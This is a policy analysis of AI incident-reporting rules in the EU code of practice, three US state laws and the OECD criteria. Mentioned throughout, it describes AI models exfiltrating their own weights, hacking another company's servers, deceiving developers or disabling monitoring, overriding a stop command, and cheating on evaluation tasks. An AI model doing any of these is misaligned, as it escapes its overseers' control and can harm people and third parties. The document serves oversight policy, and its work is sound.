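Measure 9.3 sets four deadlines for the initial report, depending on the harm, and two more for later reports. Quotations are from the Code.

| Report | Latest date | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident" |
| Initial: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same words |
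| Initial: death of a person | 10 days | The same words |
| Initial: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | The same words |
| Intermediate, while the incident is unresolved | At least every 4 weeks | "after the initial report" |
| Final | 60 days | "after the serious incident has been resolved" |

Suppose the police tell the developer on 9 March that the hospital's attacker used its model. The death alone would give the developer until 19 March, but the break-in is also a serious cybersecurity breach, so the initial report is due by 14 March. The two-day limit doesn't apply because the hospital got its records back. If the developer files on 14 March, updates are due by 11 April and 9 May. If it resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July.

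The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which can be long after it learns of the incident. A developer that read about the hospital in a newspaper on 5 March, but did not know its model was involved, would not yet have had a deadline. To limit how much companies benefit from not knowing, Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases. They must also tell users and downstream companies about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

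Signatories must also report if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm, but the deadline still runs from when they become aware of the model's involvement. A developer could argue that it was not aware until it had confirmed the suspicion. That reading would make the words about suspicion nearly redundant, so it is safer to count from the day the suspicion became reasonable. The deadlines also apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

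The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days match those for high-risk systems, except that Article 73 sets a two-day limit for a widespread infringement, while the Code allows 15 days for any infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. If an update to a general-purpose model caused hiring tools to reject women in several member states, the provider of a hiring tool could have two days to report while the developer of the model had 15.

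An incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The signatory therefore has considerable control over when the 60 days begin. It has little reason to delay, because it must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, but it might be tempted to declare the incident resolved too soon. This is still stricter than the high-risk rules, which set no deadline for the complete report.

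#### Grouping and retention

If several similar serious incidents occur within the reporting timelines, a signatory may include them all in the reports on the first one, provided it meets the first one's deadlines. One set of reports could therefore cover thirty attacks that used the same method within a fortnight. The Code doesn't define "similar", and the nine items don't include a count of incidents, so the number of reports could be a very poor measure of the number of incidents.

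Signatories must keep all relevant information they gather under Commitment 9 for a minimum of five years. The period starts when they document the information or when the incident happens, whichever comes later. If a developer documented a weakness in its filters in 2026 and an attacker exploited it in 2028, the developer would have to keep that record until at least 2033.

### The five-day category for cybersecurity breaches

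The five-day limit, which has no equivalent in Article 73, covers serious cybersecurity breaches, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Weights are the numerical values that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and can try to remove its safeguards through further training. Self-exfiltration is when a model copies itself out of secure storage.

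A theft of weights doesn't obviously cause any of the four harms in Article 3(49). It doesn't injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, and the developer still has its own copy. The developer could argue that the theft harms its property, since the weights are valuable partly because they are secret. But the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems refers to property that has lost its intended use, and stolen weights still work. A breach that exposed users' conversations would fit the definition better, because EU law protects personal data as a fundamental right.

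The Code cannot widen the definition of "serious incident", because the Act defines that term and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over any competing interpretation. On the strictest reading, a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four harms, and the five-day limit only makes some reports due sooner. That would be odd, since the category expressly names the theft of weights. The Code also calls for its commitments to be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, so a report made only after someone had misused them would come too late to be of much use.

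The purposive reading better describes what signatories promised, so a signatory whose model weights are stolen should report the theft within five days. It is much less certain that the Commission could fine a company for failing to report, particularly if the company had never signed the Code. Article 55 separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the model, so a company could still be penalized for poor protection.

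The drafting is also awkward because the deadline applies where the model's involvement *led to* the breach. That wording fits a model that attacks another company's servers, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch consider that incident reportable under the Act, but warn that future ones may not be. The wording fits poorly when a person steals the weights by copying them from a server, because the stolen model did nothing to cause the theft. The drafters must have meant to include such thefts, since the glossary's definition of exfiltration covers any "unauthorised actor".

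### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but ultimately did not. The AI Act doesn't use the term. Hennis counts three appearances in the Code, each of which makes near misses a source of information for managing risk:

- Under Measure 1.3, they can require a signatory to reassess its safety framework.
- Under Measure 2.1, the signatory takes them into account when identifying systemic risks.
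- Under Measure 7.6, they can be grounds for updating the report that the signatory gives the AI Office on each model.

Hennis concludes that the Code has a high threshold for reporting and a much lower one for tracking. This is broadly right, but the count leaves out item 9 of the incident report, which lists near-miss data as an example of a pattern connected to a serious incident. In the hospital case, the 58 blocked attempts would go into the final report, where they might show that the attack was predictable.

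A near miss on its own doesn't require an incident report, however alarming it is. The AI Office may still learn of it indirectly, because a signatory that updates its framework or its report on a model in response to near misses must give the Office the new version within five business days of its confirmation. That could be months after the event, and the Code sets no deadline for reporting the near miss.

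The line between a near miss and exfiltration can be thin, because the glossary defines exfiltration as "access *or* transfer" of weights from their secure storage. Suppose a model under test tries to copy its weights to an outside server and a firewall blocks the transfer. If the model opened the files without authorization, the developer may already have to file a five-day report.

### Why a report is not an admission

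A recital in the Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A developer often has to report before it knows whether it was at fault. If filing counted as an admission, its lawyers would have reason to wait for the investigation to finish or to argue that the event fell below the reporting threshold. Hennis thinks the recital was meant to remove that incentive.

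According to the same recital, one reason to track information in advance is that the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a developer learns of a serious incident. Engineers are unlikely to keep good notes if they fear that every internal note will become proof of guilt.

Act legal compares the principle to the notification of personal data breaches under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, where a report doesn't automatically lead to sanctions. It doubts that the principle will hold in practice. There are grounds for doubt, because the principle is part of a voluntary code and gives no immunity from fines or lawsuits. The protection is also narrower than the disclaimer on the high-risk template, which says the provider does not accept that its system failed or caused the incident. A Code report must eventually include a root cause analysis, with any failures of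 the developer's safeguards. The Act's confidentiality rules cover what the AI Office receives, but the AI Office also enforces the duty.

It is too early to tell how much the recital has encouraged companies to report. Hennis uses the recital to explain why OpenAI would report its agents' takeover of a German wiki, which may not have met the legal threshold. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published ten days later, says the company did not report that incident and suggests that OpenAI interprets the duty rather narrowly.

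## The state reports: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois each require only four items of information in a report, compared with nine in the EU code of practice and 76 lettered fields in the EU's draft high-risk template.

Illinois was the last of the three to legislate. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

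### The four fields

The prescribed items match word for word in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The sample answers below come from an invented case in which a developer uses an unreleased frontier model to run the robots in its own laboratory, the model overrides a stop command, and a robot arm breaks a technician's wrist.

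| Field | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Date of the critical safety incident | 3 May 2027 |
| Reasons the incident qualifies | The developer lost control of a frontier model, which caused bodily injury |
| Short and plain statement | A few sentences on the stop command, the robot arm and the injury |
| Whether the incident was associated with internal use | Yes |

The second field, where the developer explains why its incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, is the most informative. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death or injury, so the developer will usually have to mention that someone was hurt.

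The California report has no field for the model's name or version, the number of people harmed, the place, the cause or the corrective action. It also has no field for the date on which the developer discovered the incident. California's deadline runs from that date, so an official with only the report's four answers could not tell whether it was on time.

A conscientious developer would put much of this in the short statement, but another could write two vague sentences there and still answer every question. Officials would then struggle to compare the two reports.

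California and New York tell the office that builds the reporting channel to include the four items. They require the developer only to report the incident. Illinois specifies what the developer must report, but lists only the first three items, so a developer that left the internal-use question blank would arguably have complied. The omission may be a drafting error. The law firm Jones Walker gives the same three items for New York's original law, and the Illinois drafters could have combined two sources.

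The offices can presumably add questions, but a developer in California may not have to answer them. The reporting section of SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to designate federal rules that can replace the state report.

### What the offices have published

California has a working portal that accepts reports of critical safety incidents and the periodic summaries of internal-use risk described below. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, directs developers and members of the public to the portal from its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page does not list the portal's questions, so it is unclear whether California asks for more than the four items.

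New York is less far along. DIGIT, the office that will receive the state's incident reports, got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened registration on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*). It does not appear to have published an incident form or any regulations, although the reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027.

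DIGIT has the clearest power to lengthen its report because it can add requirements by regulation. The clause granting this power, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), includes the phrase "post-critical safety incident information", which could cover a root cause analysis or a list of corrective actions.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same words. The definition has four categories.

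| Category | Actual harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Yes, apparently on a very large scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer by a frontier model | None, but several other conditions apply |

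A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
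- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The exclusions cover information that is publicly available from other sources, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. In Illinois, a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

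The size of the harm matters in the second category but hardly at all in the first and third, which leads to odd results. The technician's broken wrist is reportable because any bodily injury counts once a developer has lost control of its model. But if a terrorist used a frontier model to make a nerve agent and killed 12 people, the developer might not have to report it. If nobody had accessed the weights without authorization, and the model had done what its user told it to and hadn't deceived its developer, only the second category could apply, and 12 deaths is well below its threshold of 50. An attorney general could argue that the risk had materialized on a smaller scale than it might have. But scale is part of the definition of the risk, so the developer would have a good case for not reporting.

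The laws do not define "loss of control" either. In the hospital case from the previous section, an attacker bypassed a model's safeguards and a patient died. The developer had lost control in the sense that its restrictions failed, but the attacker was still directing the model. If the term covers only models that act against everyone's instructions, the states would receive no report of that death.

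#### The fourth category

The fourth category is the only one that can produce a report before anyone is hurt. To qualify, an incident has to meet five conditions at once:

1. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques.
2. It uses them against its developer. Deceiving a customer is not enough.
3. Its deception subverts the developer's controls or monitoring.
4. This happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
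5. The manner in which it happens "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The fourth condition excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it. Developers run these evaluations as safety tests, and without the exception they could have to report the successful ones. The exception is fairly narrow, though. If a model disabled its monitoring during a test of its programming skills, the incident would still meet the fourth condition, because that test was not designed to elicit deception.

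The fifth condition is probably the hardest to meet because it includes the full definition of catastrophic risk. Suppose a model working on a developer's own software hides a change to the log files from the engineers. That could easily meet the first four conditions, but one hidden change seldom shows that a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage has become materially more likely, as the fifth requires.

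Lawyers' summaries of this definition may be inaccurate. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) attaches the fifth condition to the part of "catastrophic risk" about models that evade control, and omits the exception for evaluations. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) includes that exception and has the fifth condition only in the category on deception.

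### New York's original law and the March 2026 amendment

New York's first test for what must be reported was much wider. The governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after the legislature passed it in June. It required reports of "safety incidents", which JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes as events that provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An event could qualify even if nobody was hurt. Jones Walker's list of qualifying events includes the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a frontier model.

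The governor had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and these were made through a chapter amendment, a second bill that revises a law soon after its signing. Pozza and colleagues report that lawmakers introduced it on 6 January 2026, that it passed the second chamber on 11 March, and that the governor signed it on 27 March. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, according to the text published by the New York State Senate.

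The new article adopted California's thresholds for developers and models and its definition of a critical safety incident. It also added the question about internal use to the original three fields. It kept the 72-hour deadline, but a developer that discovers a theft of its weights must report it within that time only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, or if another category applies. The original law would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft was evidence of increased risk.

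New York therefore asks for faster reports than California about events that both states define in the same way. The shared definition makes things somewhat simpler for developers, since one legal analysis will usually show whether an incident is reportable in all three states. However, DIGIT will not receive the reports that would have arrived before anyone was hurt.

### Is the bar too high and the report too thin?

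OpenAI arguably did not have to report the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 to any of the three states. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written after the breach by two researchers at the Institute for Law and AI (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), criticizes both the definition and the fields. It argues that the laws require developers to know too much before they report. Reporting is meant to produce information about events that nobody yet understands, but it may take a long investigation to establish whether a model deceived its developer or simply tried every available way to finish a task.

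The categories based on harm have a different weakness, which is that they cover events the government would hear about anyway, such as a model helping to kill dozens of people. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm. More generally, they want the duty to report to depend on whether the information is likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. Their proposed examples include unexpected events, signs of advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures.

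That general test would be hard to apply on its own. A developer would have at least as much room to argue about whether an event would change an official's mind as about whether a model was deceptive. Arnold and Llerena partly address this by asking for narrow rulemaking powers, so that an agency could list the events it wants reported and revise the list as it learns.

On content, they compile questions that experts raised about the breach and that a date and a brief summary would not answer:

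- How hard was it to escape from the test environment?
- What instructions and incentives did the models have?
- How did their safeguards differ from those of the public versions?
- How long did the company take to detect and contain the breach?
- Had similar incidents given any warning?
- Was any of the harm still going on?

One defense of the current laws is that they were meant to be limited. A 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency and is narrower than its predecessor, which the governor had vetoed. When the analysis was written, SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe was more than 100 deaths. The legislature's findings also mention wanting to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

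There is also a practical argument for keeping the reporting criteria narrow. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every deceptive act were reportable, developers might file reports every day and officials might stop reading them. A short form can also be filed more quickly.

These are good reasons for either a narrow trigger or a short form, but not obviously for both. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reports are brief, a law can cover more events and reserve the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. They also suggest that where a full report would interfere with the response to an incident, a developer could send a simple notice first and the details after the incident is over. The EU code of practice already works roughly this way.

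The high threshold for reporting seems a more serious problem than reports with too little detail, because the office may never hear of incidents that fall below it. When a report lacks detail, the office can at least ask the developer for more, even if its power to insist on an answer is uncertain.

### Deadlines and recipients

The laws differ most in their deadlines. In the laboratory case, suppose the accident happens on 3 May 2027. At noon the next day, the engineers find logs showing that the model overrode the stop command. On 10 May, the company's lawyers conclude that the incident qualifies.

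| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (one agency), and the Attorney General |
| Time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination that it occurred, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it did | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it occurred |
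| Latest date in the laboratory case | 19 May | Noon on 7 May | Noon on 7 May |
| Reports on models below the frontier threshold | Encouraged | No provision | Encouraged |
| First annual summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The dates in the table apply if the logs were enough to start each reporting period. A developer could argue for later dates. SB 53, for example, does not define "discovering". If a developer discovers a critical safety incident only when its lawyers have classified it as one, the California deadline would be 25 May.

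New York's 72 hours run from either the company's determination that an incident occurred or its learning of facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. Counting from the lawyers' determination would put the deadline on 13 May, but it is safer to count from whichever comes first. A company normally learns the facts before it reaches a conclusion, so the words about reasonable belief would have almost no effect if it could always wait for the conclusion. Illinois avoided this problem by leaving out the determination.

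#### Imminent danger

All three laws have a separate 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The laws don't specify what this notice must contain, so a phone call might be enough. Pozza and colleagues note that a developer in New York that has alerted the police must still report to DIGIT within 72 hours.

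The notice is of limited use for prevention because it applies only to a *critical safety incident* that poses such a risk. If thieves copy a model's weights and threaten to use them in an attack the next day, the theft is not yet a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt, so on a literal reading the 24 hours have not begun. The deadline would apply if the model in the laboratory still controlled other robots near people after the first injury. It could also apply to a deceptive model, since the fourth category requires no injury. These clauses would not require developers to warn the police about the threatened attack, though most presumably would.

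#### Corrections and reports from the public

In all three states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report" but does not have to. It could leave the report unchanged even if the technician's injury turned out to be permanent or the model had hurt two other people. The EU code requires its signatories to submit updates.

Members of the public, such as the injured technician, a customer or an outside researcher, can use the same channels. Officials must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. Outsiders will also find it hard to explain on the form why an incident qualifies, because few of them know whether a model's training passed the compute threshold or whether the model was deceiving its developer.

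In Illinois, as in New York, only large frontier developers can face a civil penalty for failing to report. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

### Confidentiality, sharing and annual summaries

Journalists cannot obtain the reports through public-records requests. Each law exempts them from the state's own disclosure statute.

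California's emergency office and its attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, and Illinois has a similar list. New York's wording is broader. DIGIT may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include other states, and must consider sending them to New York's attorney general. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to send the reports to other states securely. However, New York's exemption refers only to its own public-records law, so confidentiality elsewhere would depend on the law of the state that received the copy.

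California and Illinois require officials to "strongly consider" the risks of sharing, such as exposing trade secrets or weakening a developer's cybersecurity, while New York allows but doesn't require them to do so.

Legislators will regularly see only the anonymized annual summary. New York and Illinois will also use it to recommend changes to their laws. Because the bar for reporting is high, California's first summary may well describe few incidents or none. Small numbers would also make anonymity difficult. If the only report were of a laboratory accident that had already been in the news, removing the developer's name would not hide much.

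### Quarterly summaries of internal-use risk

Large frontier developers must also send each state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" resulting from internal use of their frontier models, whether or not an incident has occurred. The summary is due every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the office in writing, while in New York, DIGIT has to agree to the change.

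These summaries are the closest the states have to a channel for near misses. If a model hid its actions from engineers but the episode did not meet all five conditions of the fourth category, the next summary might still include it. It might also be left out, because the laws prescribe no fields for the summary and no minimum standard for the assessment behind it. A developer's published safety framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risk from internal use, which gives the developer some reason to assess that risk properly. But Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum requirements, companies have an incentive to assess less rigorously or not at all.

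They also criticize limits on what states can do with the results. The sharing clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not the summaries, while New York's covers both. Yet information about unreleased models may be the most relevant to national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility.

### Proposals to amend SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and wants developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) also covers the request.

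OpenAI defines a potential serious incident narrowly as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face breach quite closely. It would not cover a theft of the developer's own weights that injured nobody, or a model that deceived its developer without reaching anyone else's systems. Arnold and Llerena would probably want both reported. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. Requiring reports of more kinds of incidents would not by itself add anything to the four fields.

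Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, has also criticized the gap (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But OpenAI's request came only ten days before the end of the legislative session, and the September 2025 version of SB 53 still appears to be the law. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed ensuring that the government gets sufficient information on serious incidents among the things California needs to do.

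California reviews its three frontier definitions every year, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites comments for the review. The review is unlikely to fill the gap because it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Changing that definition would take a separate bill.

New York may act first. In November, StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026) described a proposal that would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly restrict computing power.

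## The OECD reporting criteria

The OECD's voluntary criteria are meant for anyone who knows of an incident, not only the company behind the system. Governments and operators of incident databases can build forms from them, and a patient or journalist can answer many of them as well as a developer can. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative that works through the OECD, approved the list in December 2024, and the OECD published it in early 2025.

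The OECD intends the list to support both mandatory and voluntary reporting and to complement national schemes. The list specifies the data in a report but not the interface for collecting it. A country that adopts the criteria still has to set its own deadlines and penalties and decide who receives reports, and it can make more of the criteria mandatory. The OECD accepts that some regulators will need additional information, for example about causes and mitigations, from "specific actors with privileged access", which in practice mostly means developers.

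### The 29 criteria

Seven criteria are mandatory, and 16 have fixed answer lists, most of which include "other".

| Group | Criterion | Mandatory | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 1. Title | Yes | Free text |
| | 2. Description | Yes | Free text |
| | 3. How the AI system is related to the incident | Yes | Fixed list of six links, with free text |
| | 4. Submitter | Yes | Free text, and a fixed list of relations to the incident |
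| | 5. Date of first known occurrence | | Date |
| | 6. Countries where the incident occurred | | Fixed list |
| | 7. Supporting material | Yes | Text, web links or uploaded files |
| | 8. Name and version of the system or product | | Free text |
| | 9. Organizations that developed or deployed it | | Free text |
| Harm details | 10. Severity | Yes | Fixed list, from hazard to disaster |
| | 11. Type of harm | Yes | Fixed list of seven types |
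| | 12. Quantification of harm | | Fixed list, including deaths, injuries and economic losses |
| | 13. Link to unintended or wrongful use | | Checkbox and short explanation |
| People and planet | 14. Affected stakeholders | | Fixed list |
| | 15. Adverse impacts on human or fundamental rights | | Checkbox and short explanation |
| | 16. Associated OECD AI Principles | | Fixed list |
| Economic context | 17. Industry | | Fixed list (an international standard classification) |
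| | 18. Business function | | Fixed list |
| | 19. Link to critical infrastructure | | Checkbox and fixed list of 15 sectors |
| | 20. Breadth of deployment | | Fixed list, from pilot project to widespread |
| Data and input | 21. Link to training data | | Checkbox and short explanation |
| AI model | 22. Link to the model | | Checkbox and short explanation |
| | 23. Usage rights | | Fixed list of license types |
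| | 24. Link to interaction of several AI systems | | Checkbox and short explanation |
| Task and output | 25. Tasks of the system | | Fixed list |
| | 26. Maximum level of autonomy | | Fixed list of four levels |
| Other information | 27. Actions taken | | Fixed list, with free text |
| | 28. Steps to reproduce the incident | | Free text |
| | 29. Additional information | | Free text |

The date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it are all optional. A report could therefore meet the minimum without any of them, though the submitter might mention them in the description. This makes sense if outsiders are to file reports, because a rejected job applicant who suspects that a hiring tool filters out women may not know who built the tool or when the problem began. But if two applicants report the same tool, an official may be unable to connect their reports. The list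 also does not include a reference number for the incident.

The applicant would still have to classify the link between the system and the incident, which she is poorly placed to do. Three of the six options cover direct involvement: the system was the main cause, contributed, or failed to act when it should have. The other three cover indirect involvement. One of these combines overreliance with intentional misuse, so a physician who trusts a wrong recommendation and an agency that secretly uses facial recognition would fall under the same option. A country adopting the list would benefit from separating these cases because they call for very different responses.

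Two of the answer formats also look unfinished. Submitters can select several levels of severity for one incident, although a single choice would be easier to analyze. For quantification of harm, they can select "death" or "injury", but the OECD doesn't specify where to enter the number.

### How the OECD chose the criteria

The OECD drew on four resources: its own framework for classifying AI systems, the independent AI Incident Database, its portal on product recalls, and its AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), which collects news reports of AI harms. From these it identified 88 possible criteria and chose 29. It included ten because they appeared in at least three of the four resources, and added the other 19 because it considered the information essential and the first ten did not cover it.

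The OECD cut technical criteria the most. It kept only four of the 25 candidates on training data and AI models, compared with nine of the 14 on basic facts about the incident. This keeps the list usable for people who don't work for the developer, but limits what an engineer could learn from a completed report.

None of the four resources behind the OECD list is a form that a company sends to a regulator soon after an accident. This may be why the list has only one date field and lacks fields for when the company discovered the incident and whether the report is preliminary or final. A regulator that enforces deadlines would have to add the two missing fields.

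### Incidents, serious incidents and hazards

The severity criterion depends on definitions in the OECD paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). An AI *incident* causes actual harm, while an AI *hazard* could plausibly lead to an incident, so near misses count as hazards. A *serious* AI incident causes harm that passes a higher threshold. The table compares the OECD's definitions of an incident and a serious incident with the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

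| Element | OECD: AI incident | OECD: serious AI incident | EU AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | Development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems | The same | "Incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" |
| Causation | Direct or indirect | Direct or indirect | Direct or indirect |
| (a) Health | Injury or harm to the health of a person or group | Death, or serious harm to the health of a person or group | Death, or serious harm to a person's health |
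| (b) Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management *and* operation | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management *and* operation | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management *or* operation |
| (c) Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights | *Serious* violation of human rights, or *serious* breach of the same laws | Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights |
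| (d) Property and surroundings | Harm to property, *communities* or the environment | Serious harm to property, *communities* or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

The "and" in the OECD's point (b) probably makes little difference. Perset and Aranda based their wording on a version of the AI Act that also had "and", and nothing in their paper suggests that an incident must disrupt both management and operation.

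#### Rights

Point (c) of the OECD's definition covers more kinds of rights than the EU's but requires the violation or breach to be serious. The mention of labor and intellectual property rights makes less difference in the EU, where the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property and fair working conditions, than in countries where these rights come from ordinary legislation.

Timing is a bigger difference. Perset and Aranda point out that developing a system can cause harm before anyone deploys it widely, for example if a company infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary information. The EU definition requires an incident or malfunction of a system. A model trained on pirated books may work as intended, so a provider could argue there was no incident to report.

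The draft EU guidance brings the EU closer to the OECD by reading "serious" into point (c), but its large-scale test is stricter than anything in the OECD's definition. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a man from Atlanta who spent ten days in jail after faulty facial recognition linked him to a handbag theft in Louisiana. This would probably be a serious incident under the OECD's definition, but if it happened in an EU country, a single wrongful arrest might not be reportable under the draft guidance.

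#### Communities and property

The EU definition has no equivalent of the OECD's "communities" category, which Perset and Aranda would use for harm to democratic processes in countries that do not regard elections as critical infrastructure. If an AI system gave thousands of voters in one district the wrong polling date, the harm to the community could be enough to meet the OECD definition. Under the EU definition, the provider would have to ask whether the system had infringed obligations that protect the right to vote.

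The draft EU guidance mentions the functioning of democratic institutions only as an example of an interest that a widespread infringement can harm, and the infringement must itself be a serious incident.

The OECD also defines property more broadly, to include financial losses and damage to an organization's reputation. The same OECD article describes a woman who lost €830,000 to scammers using deepfakes of the actor Brad Pitt, which counts as harm to property under this definition. The EU draft's test of lost use and damage above 5% of the purchase price makes little sense for stolen savings.

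#### Thresholds

Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. Two countries could therefore use the OECD's severity list and still classify identical incidents differently, which would make their counts of serious incidents hard to compare even if their forms matched.

### Does the EU form align with the OECD criteria?

The European Commission states in its draft guidance that incident monitoring under the AI Act is meant to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible". A Commission official, Irina Orssich, co-chaired the expert group behind the OECD's definitions and criteria. Perset and Aranda modeled their definition of a serious incident on the AI Act, so some of the resemblance comes from the OECD following the EU.

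The table compares the European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems with five of the OECD's seven mandatory criteria. It omits the other two, title and description, because any incident form has space for a narrative and a title adds little to it.

| OECD criterion | Closest field on the EU form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3. How the system is related to the incident | "Likely causality", in the main narrative; root causes, in a final report | Free text only |
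| 4. Submitter | Tick-box for the submitter's role, and contact details | Good match, with fewer roles |
| 7. Supporting material | None | Missing |
| 10. Severity | None | Missing |
| 11. Type of harm | Eight classification boxes | Partial match |

The EU form matches the OECD criteria most closely on submitters. It asks for much fuller contact details but has no separate boxes for users, affected people or public interest groups, which is understandable because providers will usually complete it.

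The types of harm on the EU form and the OECD list only partly match. The EU form has one box for death and another for harm to health, which includes psychological harm. The OECD list puts death and physical harm to health in one category and psychological harm in another. An official converting an EU report into OECD terms would have to read the narrative to find out whether harm to health was physical or psychological. The OECD list also includes reputational harm, which has no box on the EU form.

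The EU form leaves out severity, which is reasonable because only serious incidents are supposed to be reported on it. But a provider can also use the form to close a case as non-reportable, and an official could not then tell from the tick-boxes whether the event was a lesser incident, a hazard or neither. The official also could not identify what the OECD calls an AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

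The other two gaps are harder to excuse, because Article 73 of the AI Act does not appear to prevent the European Commission from adding a field for supporting files or a list of links between the system and the incident.

Choosing different criteria would have changed the score. The system's name and version, its developer and the actions taken have clear counterparts on the EU form, while the affected stakeholders and the system's level of autonomy do not. The claim of alignment is fairly well supported for the definitions but poorly supported for the form. The form is still a draft, so the Commission could close most of the gaps by adding a few tick-boxes.

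### Use of the criteria since 2025

The OECD does not appear to have revised the 29 criteria, and no government appears to have adopted them as its reporting form. In May 2026, the OECD revised its separate Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which companies use to publish how they manage AI risks in general. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* cites a French research center's finding that EU rules cover the subjects of 80% of that framework's questions. Of the covered questions, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, which is just under half of all the framework's questions.

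The OECD is the main user of its own incident criteria, which it applies through AIM. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models classify AI-related events as incidents, hazards or unrelated. Another model then reads three articles about each incident or hazard and fills in details such as the country, severity and type of harm.

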